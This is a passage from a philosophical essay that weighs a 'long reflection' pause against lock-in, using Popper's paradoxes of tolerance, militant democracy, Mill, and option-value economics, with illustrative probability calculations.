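According to Alexander, Utopian planning needs leaders who can persuade people to make sacrifices, successors who stay committed to the plan, and enough knowledge of what society needs. He thinks the lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, because every society has to worry about its leaders and their successors. Popper had said that planners cannot have this knowledge because nobody has enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander points out that Popper's argument leaves open the possibility of gaining that experience.

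But Alexander adds that the Soviet Union tried to get it and failed. Its planners used forecasts of the death rate to decide how many coffins undertakers should make. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the undertakers had to make the other 200 anyway. Planners also measured success by how much raw material workers used, so sofas got bigger and chandeliers became heavy enough to risk damaging the ceilings. Alexander concludes that Popper was right about rebuilding a whole society, even though Popper's reason was faulty.

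Alexander rejects Popper's assumption that the only alternative is to deal with problems one at a time. Some problems are intertwined, so that solving one makes another worse. Suppose a country rates 5 out of 10 as it stands, 4 if it reforms only its taxes, 3 if it reforms only its pensions, and 8 if it reforms both. A government that makes one reform at a time, and only if that reform improves things, will stay at 5. Alexander thinks it should work on the whole set of problems together, which he calls multifaceted social engineering, and accept that things may get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted, but neither tried to rebuild everything, and both had enthusiastic public support.

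The disagreement is smaller than Alexander makes it sound. Popper's list of acceptable piecemeal reforms included unemployment insurance and budgeting to prevent depressions, which covers a good part of the New Deal. He objected to changing so much at once that nobody could learn from the results, and it is debatable whether Roosevelt or Attlee did that.

Alexander's examples show that a government can coordinate large-scale reforms without becoming a dictatorship, but they are weaker evidence that a long reflection could avoid becoming one. Attlee's government passed its reforms within a few years, voters removed it in 1951, and its successor was free to repeal them. Alexander also says that a program has to be achievable in a time and at a cost that people are willing to bear. Everyone who agreed to a pause of several centuries would die before it ended.

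### Who agreed to it

Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to act as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. He finds it odd that MacAskill does not reflect on the danger, since most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting lock-in came about through conquest. He also points out that MacAskill's model of a society still open to many ideas, the Hundred Schools of Thought in Chinese philosophy, comes from a time known as the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks pluralism benefits from the absence of an empire, though he does not think it requires war. In his view, anyone who wants values to stay open to change should look for institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse.

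The consent objection is weak as a complaint about a philosopher writing a book. MacAskill cannot legislate, and everyone who argues for a policy tries to shape the future without permission. The long reflection would also leave more of the big decisions to later generations than most political programs do.

The objection becomes much stronger once somebody enforces a pause. Even if every adult alive voted for it, their great-grandchildren would have to live under it without a vote. Ordinary laws also bind people born after the laws passed, but those people can repeal them when they grow up.

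Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari develop this worry in their criticism of institutional longtermism, the idea that people should give significant weight to long-term effects when they design governments and laws. Schmidt and Barrett argued in 2025 that this idea is compatible with democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari disagree because they think it requires decisions that only a 90% supermajority can reverse and expert panels that can veto elected officials. Under a 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of voters could keep a law that everybody else wanted to abolish, which is the veto Hanson was worried about.

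A long reflection would not have to include rules like these, but its designers would be tempted to include them, because a pause that any new majority could lift would probably not last for centuries.

### Which pauses the argument reaches

These objections are strongest against a general pause, which would halt practically irreversible change across society. If ordinary choices add up to such change, the enforcing authority has to control ordinary choices, and it will face the problems of knowledge and criticism that Popper raised. Defenders of a general pause would have to show that ordinary choices do not add up in this way, but the last two centuries suggest that they do.

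An authority would need much less power if it had only a few things to prevent. If the world banned only launches to other stars, inspectors would have to watch launch sites and the industries that could supply them, but they could ignore where people live and how they raise their children. They would not need a theory of how society works, just as police can arrest burglars without knowing how everyone ought to live. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and Ord has called the general pause a straw man. So the argument shows that a broad pause would probably need a world government, but not that every pause would.

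Popper accepted global enforcement in principle. In a long note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, most of it written in 1942, he supported an international organization with a legislature, courts and an armed executive prepared to act. He expected it to keep the peace between states about as well as police keep the peace within them. He thought its ultimate concern should be individual people rather than states.

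Popper even worked out how to restrain a defeated aggressor. An international administration would take over the country's coast and its main sources of water power, coal and steel. Citizens could keep using them under inspection, and could appeal to courts if the administrators abused their position. He specified that the territory was "never to be returned", a surprisingly irreversible arrangement for him to recommend.

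His note also contains a warning that makes even a short list of bans look harder to enforce. Police reduce crime but never eliminate it, and he thought it a mistake to promise that an international force would make war impossible once and for all. A ban on irreversible acts may have to make that sort of promise, because one successful breach could be enough to defeat it. Suppose that one group a year tries to launch a ship to another star, and that the authority stops each attempt with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that it stops all of them for a thousand years is

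0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To raise this to 99%, it could miss only about one attempt in 100,000. Officials with that target would want to hear about an attempt long before anyone reached a launch site. A ban on a single act could therefore lead to extensive surveillance.

Several governments could share enforcement, each policing its own territory and inspecting the others, as some arms-control treaties provide. No one government would then hold all the power, but any of them might cheat, and together they could still use their power for something other than enforcing the pause.

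Schliesser quotes a claim from a paper that MacAskill cites in his discussion of AI and lock-in: if most of the world's economic and military powers set up a suitable institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. Schliesser thinks the danger is remote because the great powers are unlikely to cooperate that closely. But the long reflection requires about that much cooperation, and powers that achieved it could also create an institution that nobody could remove.

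## Popper's paradoxes and the rule against lock-in

Defenders of the long reflection can reply that every free society already forbids some things permanently, and that Popper explained why it has to. In an endnote to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he described three ways a political ideal defeats itself when people apply it without limit. If a free society may use force to prevent its own abolition, perhaps it may also do so to prevent other acts that would end all later correction. This is the defenders' most direct answer to the charge that a ban on lock-in has no place in an open society, but it justifies some bans much better than others.

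### Freedom, tolerance and democracy

*Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, a repost of an endnote by Popper (1945), starts with the paradox of freedom. If nobody restrains anybody, bullies are free to enslave the meek, and most people end up with very little freedom. Popper found the idea in Plato, who drew a different lesson from it. The paradox of tolerance is similar. If a tolerant society will not defend itself against people who want to destroy it, they will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance itself.

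The paradox of democracy is that a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Popper credited it to the philosopher Leonard Nelson and added that every theory about who should hold supreme power faces the same problem. Under the theory that the wisest person should rule, for instance, that person might wisely decide that the majority should rule instead.

The usual example is the German parliament's vote in March 1933 to hand its powers to Hitler's cabinet, which Kierstead and Johnston mention in an article for Victoria University of Wellington. The example is imperfect because the Nazis had won 44% of the vote that month, short of a majority, and by the time parliament met they had jailed many of the Communist deputies and filled the building with stormtroopers. Still, 444 deputies voted for the law and only 94 against it.

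Popper thought that a democrat could avoid the paradox by giving up the belief that the majority is always entitled to its way. In chapter 7, he based democracy on a decision to resist tyranny, with majority votes as the best means known for doing so. If a majority then votes for a tyrant, the means have failed, but a democrat can consistently go on opposing the tyrant. In his note, Popper asked for a government that answers to the public and tolerates everyone who is tolerant in return. He added that "No infallible means exist" for controlling such a government.

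This removes the contradiction but leaves practical questions. An article in Project Syndicate objects that Popper's definition of democracy, as a way to remove rulers without bloodshed, does not help when voters replace people who believe in democracy with people who don't. Chapter 7 permits democrats to resist in that case but does not specify how early they may start or which of them should decide.

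### When Popper would use force

People who cite Popper's paradox of tolerance often leave out a condition he attached to it. He considered it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant people as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He reserved the right to use force for cases in which they refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments, and teach those followers to answer with "fists or pistols".

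James Kierstead and Brian Boyd looked through Popper's letters and lectures for Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* and found that he usually had violence in mind when he discussed those limits. In a 1963 lecture in Delhi, he told a story about a jungle community that died out because it held all life sacred, including that of tigers. "Unfortunately the tigers did not reciprocate," he said. He also thought people should tolerate even what they consider a dangerous lie. In 1978, when an editor wanted to reprint part of his note on the paradox of tolerance, he insisted on the whole paragraph, because he had made the point only in passing.

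The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes the same distinction in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*. A free society must stop people who attack minorities or plan a coup, but it should respond to bigoted opinions only with argument. He points out that Americans became far more accepting of interracial marriage and same-sex relationships over fifty years in which their government censored very little. Western European countries with stricter speech laws also became more accepting, so the comparison shows that censorship was unnecessary in the United States, but not that it does harm elsewhere.

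In a 1981 essay, Popper said that people must not submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has won a majority. Kierstead and Boyd think he was still worried mainly about violence, because he expected the end of democracy to lead to it. They may be right, but the remark can also mean that abolishing democracy is bad enough in itself to justify resistance. A defender of the long reflection needs the second reading, because many of the acts that might cause lock-in are peaceful.

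### MacAskill's version

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is about values rather than governments, but his reason for locking in a few things to prevent a wider lock-in closely resembles the paradox of tolerance. In the passage Hanson quotes in his Overcoming Bias review, MacAskill fears that the most warlike ideologies would otherwise suppress the rest.

A Happier World, a group that made a video series about his book, counts reason, reflection and empathy among the values to lock in, and calls this "a paradox we're happy to live with". That attitude is reasonable, because people who entrench free speech can still argue about everything, including whether free speech is a good idea, unlike people who entrench a religion and punish heresy.

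MacAskill's second reason for ruling out lock-in is more practical. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes him as saying that people have no reason to race to lock in their values if they know nobody will be able to. They would be less tempted to neglect precautions with advanced AI, or to use military force to stay ahead. This argument resembles the case for arms control, and it works only if rivals trust the ban to hold.

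In the analogy with Popper, a free society may forbid its own abolition because people could not peacefully correct that mistake afterwards. It may therefore also forbid other acts that would be impossible to correct.

The analogy depends on the reason in the middle, and the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh gave almost exactly that reason in 1936 when defending bans on anti-democratic parties. *Weerbare democratie* (Rijpkema, 2015), a dissertation on such bans, develops his idea into a theory of democracy as self-correction. People in a democracy make a decision, live with the results, and reverse the decision if they don't like them. They cannot reverse a decision to abolish democracy this way, because it destroys the process they would use. The physicist David Deutsch has a similar rule, that people should never destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

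Van den Bergh's reason covers fewer acts than defenders of the long reflection would like. Suppose a parliament floods a valley to build a reservoir, and a rare fish dies out. The extinction is irreversible, but the process of correction survives, because voters can still dismiss the government and save the next valley. Rijpkema's theory would therefore not justify banning a party that wanted the reservoir. Similarly, a ban on settling space would need evidence that settlement damages the process of correction, not just that it uses up an option.

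### Mill's slave and Germany's constitution

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought that the law should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. People normally respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all his later liberty. Mill concluded that freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free".

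In one respect, lock-in is worse than the slave's contract, because most of the people who would lose their freedom never agreed to it. But Mill's remedy was far milder than a ban on lock-in would be. Courts would treat the contract as void, and the man could leave his master whenever he liked. No one would have to watch him or stop him from working without pay. A court cannot make a starship turn around by declaring its launch void, so people who want to prevent the launch have to act beforehand and, if necessary, by force.

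Mill also wrote that his reasoning applied to many agreements besides slavery, but that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He did not want to abolish employment contracts or mortgages, though both restrict what a person can do later.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, its constitution since 1949, comes closer to a permanent rule against lock-in. It prohibits even a unanimous parliament from passing an amendment that would affect the basic principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states that take part in lawmaking. Most lawyers had thought that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the previous constitution.

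Germany can also ban parties that seek to destroy its democratic order. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile, named this approach militant democracy in 1937. According to Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?*, governments have used such provisions to justify party bans in at least 20 European countries. Germany's Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017, it declined to ban a far-right party that it considered hostile to democracy but too weak to endanger it.

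Germany has had these powers for more than 75 years and is still a democracy, so a society can evidently put a few things beyond the reach of any majority without becoming a closed society. But Germany has done this under favorable conditions. The judges serve a single term of 12 years, a banned party can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and Germans who dislike the system can move abroad. People living under a worldwide ban on lock-in could not escape it by appealing to a foreign court or moving to another country.

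### Peaceful settlers and inventors

Popper's enemies of tolerance threaten violence, whereas people who want to settle another star may only want to be left alone. *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith 2026) presents a model of tolerance that helps in assessing this difference. Godfrey-Smith developed it with Ben Kerr to explain how tolerant people can be intolerant of intolerance without contradicting themselves.

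In the model, tolerance means not interfering with people. Coercing or constraining someone counts as interference, but arguing with them does not. First-order tolerance concerns ordinary choices, such as whom to sleep with. Second-order tolerance concerns people who interfere with those choices. A government that lets adults choose their partners and punishes anyone who harasses them for it shows first-order tolerance and second-order intolerance. Its positions are consistent because both protect the same choices.

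Suppose a few thousand volunteers build a ship and prepare to leave. They aren't threatening anyone or forcing anyone to come along. A government that stops them seems to be the first to interfere, which makes it intolerant at the first level. It can't justify this by comparing itself to the government that punishes harassment unless it shows that the settlers are also constraining someone.

The best reply is that people can constrain others without violence, and that Popper knew this. In chapter 17 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he applied the paradox of freedom to economic power. People with plenty of food can make the starving accept servitude "freely", and he wanted the state to prevent this as well as physical violence. People can also constrain those who are not yet alive. Schmidt (2023) argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that the liberal reasons for valuing freedom apply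 to future people and that effects on their freedom often deserve particular concern.

This reply works for some peaceful acts but not others. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so settlers who take one leave everyone else almost as free as before. Like all children, theirs will grow up in a place they did not choose. But a company that sent out self-copying machines to claim every star within reach would take the choice away from everyone else, even without violence.

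New technologies differ in the same way. A drug that doubled the human lifespan might change society permanently, but everyone could still object to the changes. A government that installed AI systems to run the police and courts, and designed them never to accept the government's removal, would take away everyone's ability to object, even if it acted quietly and with the approval of a majority. The relevant question is whether an act deprives other people of a say, by violence or by less familiar means.

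Replacing violence with this broader test has a drawback. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr found that if the only purpose of higher-level rules is to protect freedom at the lowest level, those rules soon become very intolerant. An enforcing authority might begin by stopping people who want to claim every star. It would next have to act against governments that let them launch, and then against anyone who trades with those governments. At each step, it could truthfully say that it was protecting other people's freedom. Popper's insistence on trying argument first helps limit this escalation, since most of those governments and their trading partners would be open to persuasion.

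### Who decides what counts as lock-in

Anyone can recognize a pistol, but experts could disagree for decades about whether a technology will cause lock-in, and somebody would have to settle the matter. Mounk's warning about censorship would apply to them, since the people who decide whom to suppress are nearly always powerful and easily persuade themselves that they are defending freedom. Nitzschner explains that critics of militant democracy make a similar charge when they call it decisionist, meaning that somebody identifies the enemies of democracy arbitrarily and without democratic justification.

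MacAskill wants to preserve a variety of values, but he also wants them to be open-minded and morally exploratory. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded people too, including those who dislike moral risks. Some religious communities teach that their doctrine is final and raise their children to believe it forever. An official looking for lock-in might see it in such a community, though its members would say they were following their conscience.

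Even an honest and competent official would make many mistakes, because real cases of lock-in are rare. Suppose that inventors produce 10,000 new technologies in a century, that 10 of them would end all later correction, and that a review board judges each one correctly 95% of the time. The board would probably catch nine or ten of the dangerous technologies. It would also ban about

0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

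harmless ones, so about 98% of its bans would be mistakes. The board would have trouble learning from these mistakes, because nobody would see what the banned technologies would have done.

Defenders can answer that courts already make difficult judgments about threats to democracy, and that the law can make those judgments narrower. Rijpkema considers two grounds for banning a party: that it rejects basic principles such as equality and freedom of religion, or that it threatens the ability to correct mistakes. He prefers the second because it is narrower and so harder to abuse. He breaks it down into things a judge can check, namely regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech. He wants independent courts to decide, with more than one level of appeal and some international supervision, and a prosecutor at some distance from politics to request the ban.

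The same approach could narrow a rule against lock-in. A judge can't tell whether a technology will "close off humanity's options", but can often tell whether a device would let a government cancel elections without help from soldiers or officials. This test would allow the religious community, provided its members could speak freely and leave. It would also allow most of the 500 harmless technologies, since few would have anything to do with elections or free speech.

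Timing is harder to get right. Rijpkema would wait until the danger from a party exceeds the harm that a ban does to democracy. He thinks it is too early to ban a party at its founding, as Turkey did with its United Communist Party, and too late once the votes are coming in and the party is about to win. His example of acting too late is Algeria, where the army canceled an election in January 1992 to stop the Islamic Salvation Front. The army ended the democratic process to keep the party from doing so, and tens of thousands of people died in the civil war that followed.

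With parties, there is usually a period when the danger is visible and a ban can still work. There may be no such period with a technology that spreads as soon as someone invents it. Officials would then have to act on weak evidence, which makes mistakes more likely and the paradox of tolerance a poorer guide. John Rawls, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, would restrict an intolerant sect only when tolerant people "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. A theoretical possibility that an invention could one day cause lock-in would not meet that condition.

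### A permanent rule against permanence

Making the rule against lock-in impossible to change would itself be a form of lock-in. Nitzschner finds this problem in even the most modest forms of militant democracy. Once a country decides that certain institutions are the essential core of democracy, they become very hard to replace, and people who propose something radically different start to look like enemies. By Rijpkema's reasoning, opposition to voting itself could be grounds for repression. Popper defended elections, but he of all people would not have ruled out that somebody might find something better.

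Making the rule easy to change does not solve the problem either. A majority that wanted to lock in its values could vote to repeal the rule first, and the paradox of democracy would return.

The way out is to make the rule slow to change rather than impossible to change. Suppose that people vote on it every 25 years and that each vote has a 5% chance of going against it, independently of the others. If one vote is enough for repeal, the chance of losing the rule at some point in a thousand years is

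1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If repeal takes two votes in a row, the chance falls to about 9%. A society that had firmly changed its mind could still repeal the rule 25 years after the first vote. Real votes would not be independent, since opinions last, but this makes the arrangement work better. Unlike a passing mood, a considered change of opinion will probably last until the second vote.

It makes sense for repeal to be harder than renewal, because if people repeal the rule too soon and somebody acts before they can restore it, they may never get another chance to correct the mistake. If they keep the rule for 25 years too long, they lose 25 years of whatever it prevented, which could be a great deal, but they could still repeal it afterwards.

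In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill himself recommends explicitly temporary commitments on questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as how to use the resources of space and which rights to give AI systems. His model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, whose members began in 1964 under interim agreements. Because those agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. In a footnote, he acknowledges that interested parties may spend heavily to gain influence just before each renewal.

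Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, proposing that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions and leave people unsure of their property whenever the date approached. His objection is a good reason to let a rule against lock-in continue unless people vote to end it.

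Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also has a possible way out of lock-in. Under Article 146, it lapses when a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the new one could drop the principles that Article 79(3) protects. But Article 146 at least reflects the view that the people who wrote the Basic Law could not speak for every later generation of Germans.

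Something would still have to stay fixed, because people can revise a rule only if they can debate it freely and count on someone to respect the result. Nitzschner would leave even the most basic institutions open to renegotiation. A reasonable compromise is to protect the institutions' purpose and leave their form open. Future people could replace elections with any other method that let them dismiss their rulers peacefully, but they could not authorize rulers whom nobody could dismiss. This is still a permanent rule in a sense, but it restricts people about as little as a permanent rule can. If a later society broke it, Popper would say that no constitution could have guaranteed that the rule would hold.

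### The narrowest rule

Popper's paradoxes support a rule that people may use force to prevent an act if it would take away others' ability to criticize and peacefully change the arrangements they live under, and if argument and milder laws cannot stop it in time. The ban should last only as long as the danger does, and people must be able to revise the rule itself.

The rule against lock-in would allow a society to stop a group from using AI to set up a dictatorship that no one could overthrow, or from altering people's brains so that they could not disagree. It would allow a society to prevent human extinction, because no one would be left to correct errors. It could also justify a temporary agreement that nobody will claim all the unclaimed resources of space, because whoever held them might become too powerful for anyone else to resist.

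The rule would not justify most of what Ord and MacAskill want to postpone or limit. If parents use a safe genetic treatment to give their children better memories, everyone remains free to criticize them and to change the law on it. A country with a fast-growing population may come to outweigh its neighbors, but it does not silence them. A single settlement around another star might commit its founders' descendants to a bad way of life, but people on Earth would still have elections and open debate, and the descendants could have them too. To justify postponing such an act for centuries, defenders would have to argue that losing an option matters in itself, even when the people who lose it can still correct their other mistakes.

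## Keeping options open and keeping error correction working

Defenders of the long reflection want many different futures to remain available, and they want people to keep the ability to notice mistakes and act on them. They tend to treat these two goals as one. In the January 2018 interview, parts of which MichaelA reproduces, MacAskill responded to humanity's probable moral errors by emphasizing "moral option value and gaining moral information". That covers having alternatives and finding out which is better, but not the institutions that would have to switch to the better one.

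The two goals usually support each other, since people cannot correct a mistake if they have no alternatives left. But a society can achieve one without the other.

### A guardian and a dam

Imagine a council of guardians that controls every launch site, gene bank and large laboratory in the world and forbids anything irreversible. The guardians are honest and do the job perfectly, but nobody can dismiss them. After a thousand years, nobody has left the solar system, and every future that was physically possible at the start is still possible. But in their second century, the guardians banned a gene therapy for a fatal childhood disease because they thought it would change humanity permanently. They were wrong, and doctors and parents knew it. Children went on dying for the next eight hundred years while the instructions for the therapy sat in an archive. The guardians fail Popper's test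 for rulers, and only they can use the options they have preserved.

In the opposite case, a society loses an option for good but keeps its ability to learn from the loss, as the Netherlands did when it closed off the Zuiderzee, a shallow bay of the North Sea. The Dutch parliament voted for the project in 1918, and engineers finished the dam in 1932. The salt water turned fresh, and the herring fishery ended. Hundreds of thousands of people now live on land that used to be seabed, so nobody is going to bring the bay back. But except during the German occupation, Dutch voters could still criticize the project and replace the governments that ran it. By the time the planners reached the last big area they meant to drain, many people had come to prefer open water, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

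A defender could object that the guardians did not preserve any options, because an option that people cannot use is not an option. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that a pause whose enforcers cannot be removed also closes options, and defenders have to count this against the pause.

The Dutch case is also reassuring partly because only a bay was at stake. If voters irrevocably granted most of the galaxy to one company, they could still dismiss their ministers afterwards, but the new ministers would have little left to decide. Working institutions are less useful once an irreversible choice has settled most of what matters.

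### Where option value comes from

Economists developed the theory of option value for decisions about forests and rivers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

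A forest in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, shows why. If people keep the forest for good, it will turn out to be worth either 320 or 60, depending on what they find in it. If they keep it for now and clear it for farming later, they get 140. Suppose, for illustration, that the high and low values are equally likely and that clearing the forest today would bring 200. Then the average results are:

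| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Keep the forest for good | (320 + 60) / 2 = 190 |
| Clear it today | 200 |
| Wait, then keep or clear it | (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 |

If the owners had to commit today, they would clear the forest. Waiting is better, because they can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. But waiting is not always better. If clearing the forest today brought 250, the owners should clear it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher making the same point. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and people then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

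Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the value of keeping the forest, C is the value of clearing it later, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

In the forest example this is 230 − 190 = 40. The first "max" represents someone choosing the better option after learning the facts. Economists can assume this happens when they model a single owner. As Fisher points out, postponing a decision has value only if the owner learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

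Suppose the owners find out that the forest is worth only 60, but the agency in charge never changes a ruling, so they have to keep it anyway. Waiting then yields an average of 190, and they would have done better to clear the forest at once. Clearing it is still physically possible, but the option is now worth nothing. A civilization has no single owner, so its institutions have to choose, and the value of its options depends on how well they choose.

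### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a long reflection. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that humanity has to make one irreversible choice, such as how to settle the galaxy, and that it would choose rightly today with a probability of 0.4. It would survive a long wait with a probability of 0.95. If its present view is wrong, it would detect the error with a probability of 0.6 and, having detected it, would correct it with a probability of 0.8. The chance that humanity survives and chooses rightly after waiting is then

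0.95 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.65

where the first 0.6 is the chance that the present view is wrong. Waiting beats acting now by a wide margin. It would still be slightly better if humanity had only a 60% chance of surviving the wait.

Now put the guardians in charge, and suppose that they correct an error that others have detected with a probability of only 0.05:

0.95 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.397

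This is slightly worse than acting now. People still have every option they had before and still find most of their errors, but they can rarely correct them.

Waiting breaks even if people correct about 6% of the errors they detect. Even rather bad institutions would meet this threshold, which favors the defenders. But the threshold rises quickly if waiting is more dangerous. With an 80% chance of surviving the wait, people would have to correct at least 28% of the errors they detect. Poor detection reduces the value of waiting just as poor correction does, because the two probabilities are multiplied. Someone who accepts Dai's list of human flaws might put the probability of detection far below 60%.

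The calculation leaves out several things. It treats a right choice made in ten thousand years as just as good as one made today, although people who could have benefited in the meantime will have died. It also assumes that a society with the right view never talks itself out of it. A commenter under *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an EA Forum post, calls this danger "option disvalue", since people who keep their options open also keep the option of going badly wrong. If a society that starts out right has a one-in-four chance of changing its mind for the worse, waiting scores

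0.95 × (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.288) ≈ 0.56

where 0.288 is the chance of starting out wrong and putting it right. Waiting still wins. In this example, the chance of changing a right view for a wrong one would have to be about two in three before acting now was better.

### When people can undo some of the errors

So far, acting now has made every error permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, another forum post, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, because the effects of an act may fade by themselves or people may be able to reverse them if they try. Let r be the share of errors from acting now that stay reversible, and suppose that people detect and correct those as well as they would have done while waiting. Acting now then scores

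0.4 + 0.6 × r × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.288r

This equals the score for waiting when r is about 0.88. If more than 88% of the errors are reversible, acting now scores higher, because people can fix nearly all the mistakes afterwards and avoid the 5% risk that comes with waiting. If a society that acted at once faced the same 5% risk, waiting would never score worse than acting.

The 88% figure is based on the assumption that people learn equally well whether they wait or act. Fisher and Hanemann explain why they might not. Biologists can look for medicines in a forest's plants without cutting down the forest, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. This is dependent learning, because only acting produces the information, and it strengthens the case for at least some drilling.

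MacAskill thinks people find moral errors by reflecting, which amounts to independent learning. Popper's method relies mostly on dependent learning, because people find out what a reform does by trying it. Both could be right about different errors. Reflection may be enough to show that a practice is cruel, but it is unlikely to show how a town on another planet will govern itself after three generations.

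Fisher and Hanemann also stress that it matters how much people have to do before they learn anything. A few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, a town on Mars whose residents could come home would teach people a lot about space settlement before anyone left for another star.

Critics of a pause would change another assumption. If the authority enforcing the pause discourages criticism, people will correct fewer errors while they wait than they would in a free society. The table shows the results if acting raises the chance of detecting an error from 0.6 to 0.9, if the pause cuts the chance of correcting one from 0.8 to 0.4, or if both are true.

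| Assumption | Score for waiting | Reversible share above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal learning and correction | 0.65 | 88% |
| Acting reveals more errors | 0.65 | 59% |
| The pause weakens correction | 0.52 | 41% |
| Both | 0.52 | 27% |

Even in the last row, waiting is better for acts whose errors are nearly all permanent, so the table does little to weaken the case for postponing only those acts. It does much more to weaken the case for postponing genetic treatments or new ways of life, since people could reverse many of the errors those might cause.

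Creating the authority may itself be hard to reverse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* compares regulation to an investment that a company cannot recover, because governments rarely repeal rules. On this reasoning, people should hesitate before setting up an authority that they may be unable to abolish. But if they wait too long, somebody may launch a ship first. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or undo the climate damage caused by waiting. When both acting and waiting may be irreversible, people have to compare how much harm each would do if it turned out to be wrong, and how likely that is.

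The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium "to freeze the status quo and to maintain flexibility for the future". In Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the purpose of the premium is to allow time to gather information. A court that halts the demolition of a building until trial does both, because the judge can lift the order after seeing the evidence. The guardians would freeze the status quo without maintaining flexibility.

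### Gloor's objection

The worked example uses averages, which hide the possibility that the people most likely to start out wrong are also the least likely to correct themselves. Lukas Gloor raised this problem in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021). He calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it recommends preventing bad outcomes, especially suffering, over creating very good ones.

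One argument for making the prevention of extinction a top priority is that people who are unsure whether humanity should spread through space can simply make sure that it survives. If later generations reflect and conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can stay at home or expand very carefully. Gloor replied that this plan makes sure people act on downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", which is a future that thoughtful and compassionate people already control. In the worst futures, such people never get control, and nobody uses the option to stop.

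He did not think the thoughtful future was the most likely one. He guessed that a nearly ideal settled galaxy was about 40 times less likely than the many outcomes in which space is settled but there is much less happiness.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz making a similar point. People who would give up settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly decently if they did so. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would make a worse decision than people would today.

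A variation on the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose careful people control half of the possible futures and careless people control the other half. Careful people have a 70% chance of starting out right and correct 80% of the errors they detect. Careless people have a 10% chance of starting out right and correct 5% of the errors they detect. Both groups detect 60% of their errors and have a 95% chance of surviving the wait.

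The average chance of starting out right is still 0.4, and the average correction rate is 42.5%. Someone who knew only these averages would calculate that waiting scores about 0.53. The correct figure is

0.95 × [½ × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05)] ≈ 0.46

so waiting gains only half as much over acting now as the averages suggest. Three quarters of the initial errors occur in the careless futures, where people correct only 3% of them.

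Gloor qualified his objection. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, so careful people could still do some good by reducing it. Later generations will also know more, and they might discover that failing to prevent suffering is a greater danger than causing it. Gloor considers this unlikely, partly because the universe looks empty and so seems to contain few other beings to rescue. He adds that moral views and outcomes may be correlated. If many people conclude after reflection that creating happiness is very important, the future will probably contain more of it than one would expect today. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, but not overwhelmingly so, and he advises people who share his values not to increase the risk of extinction.

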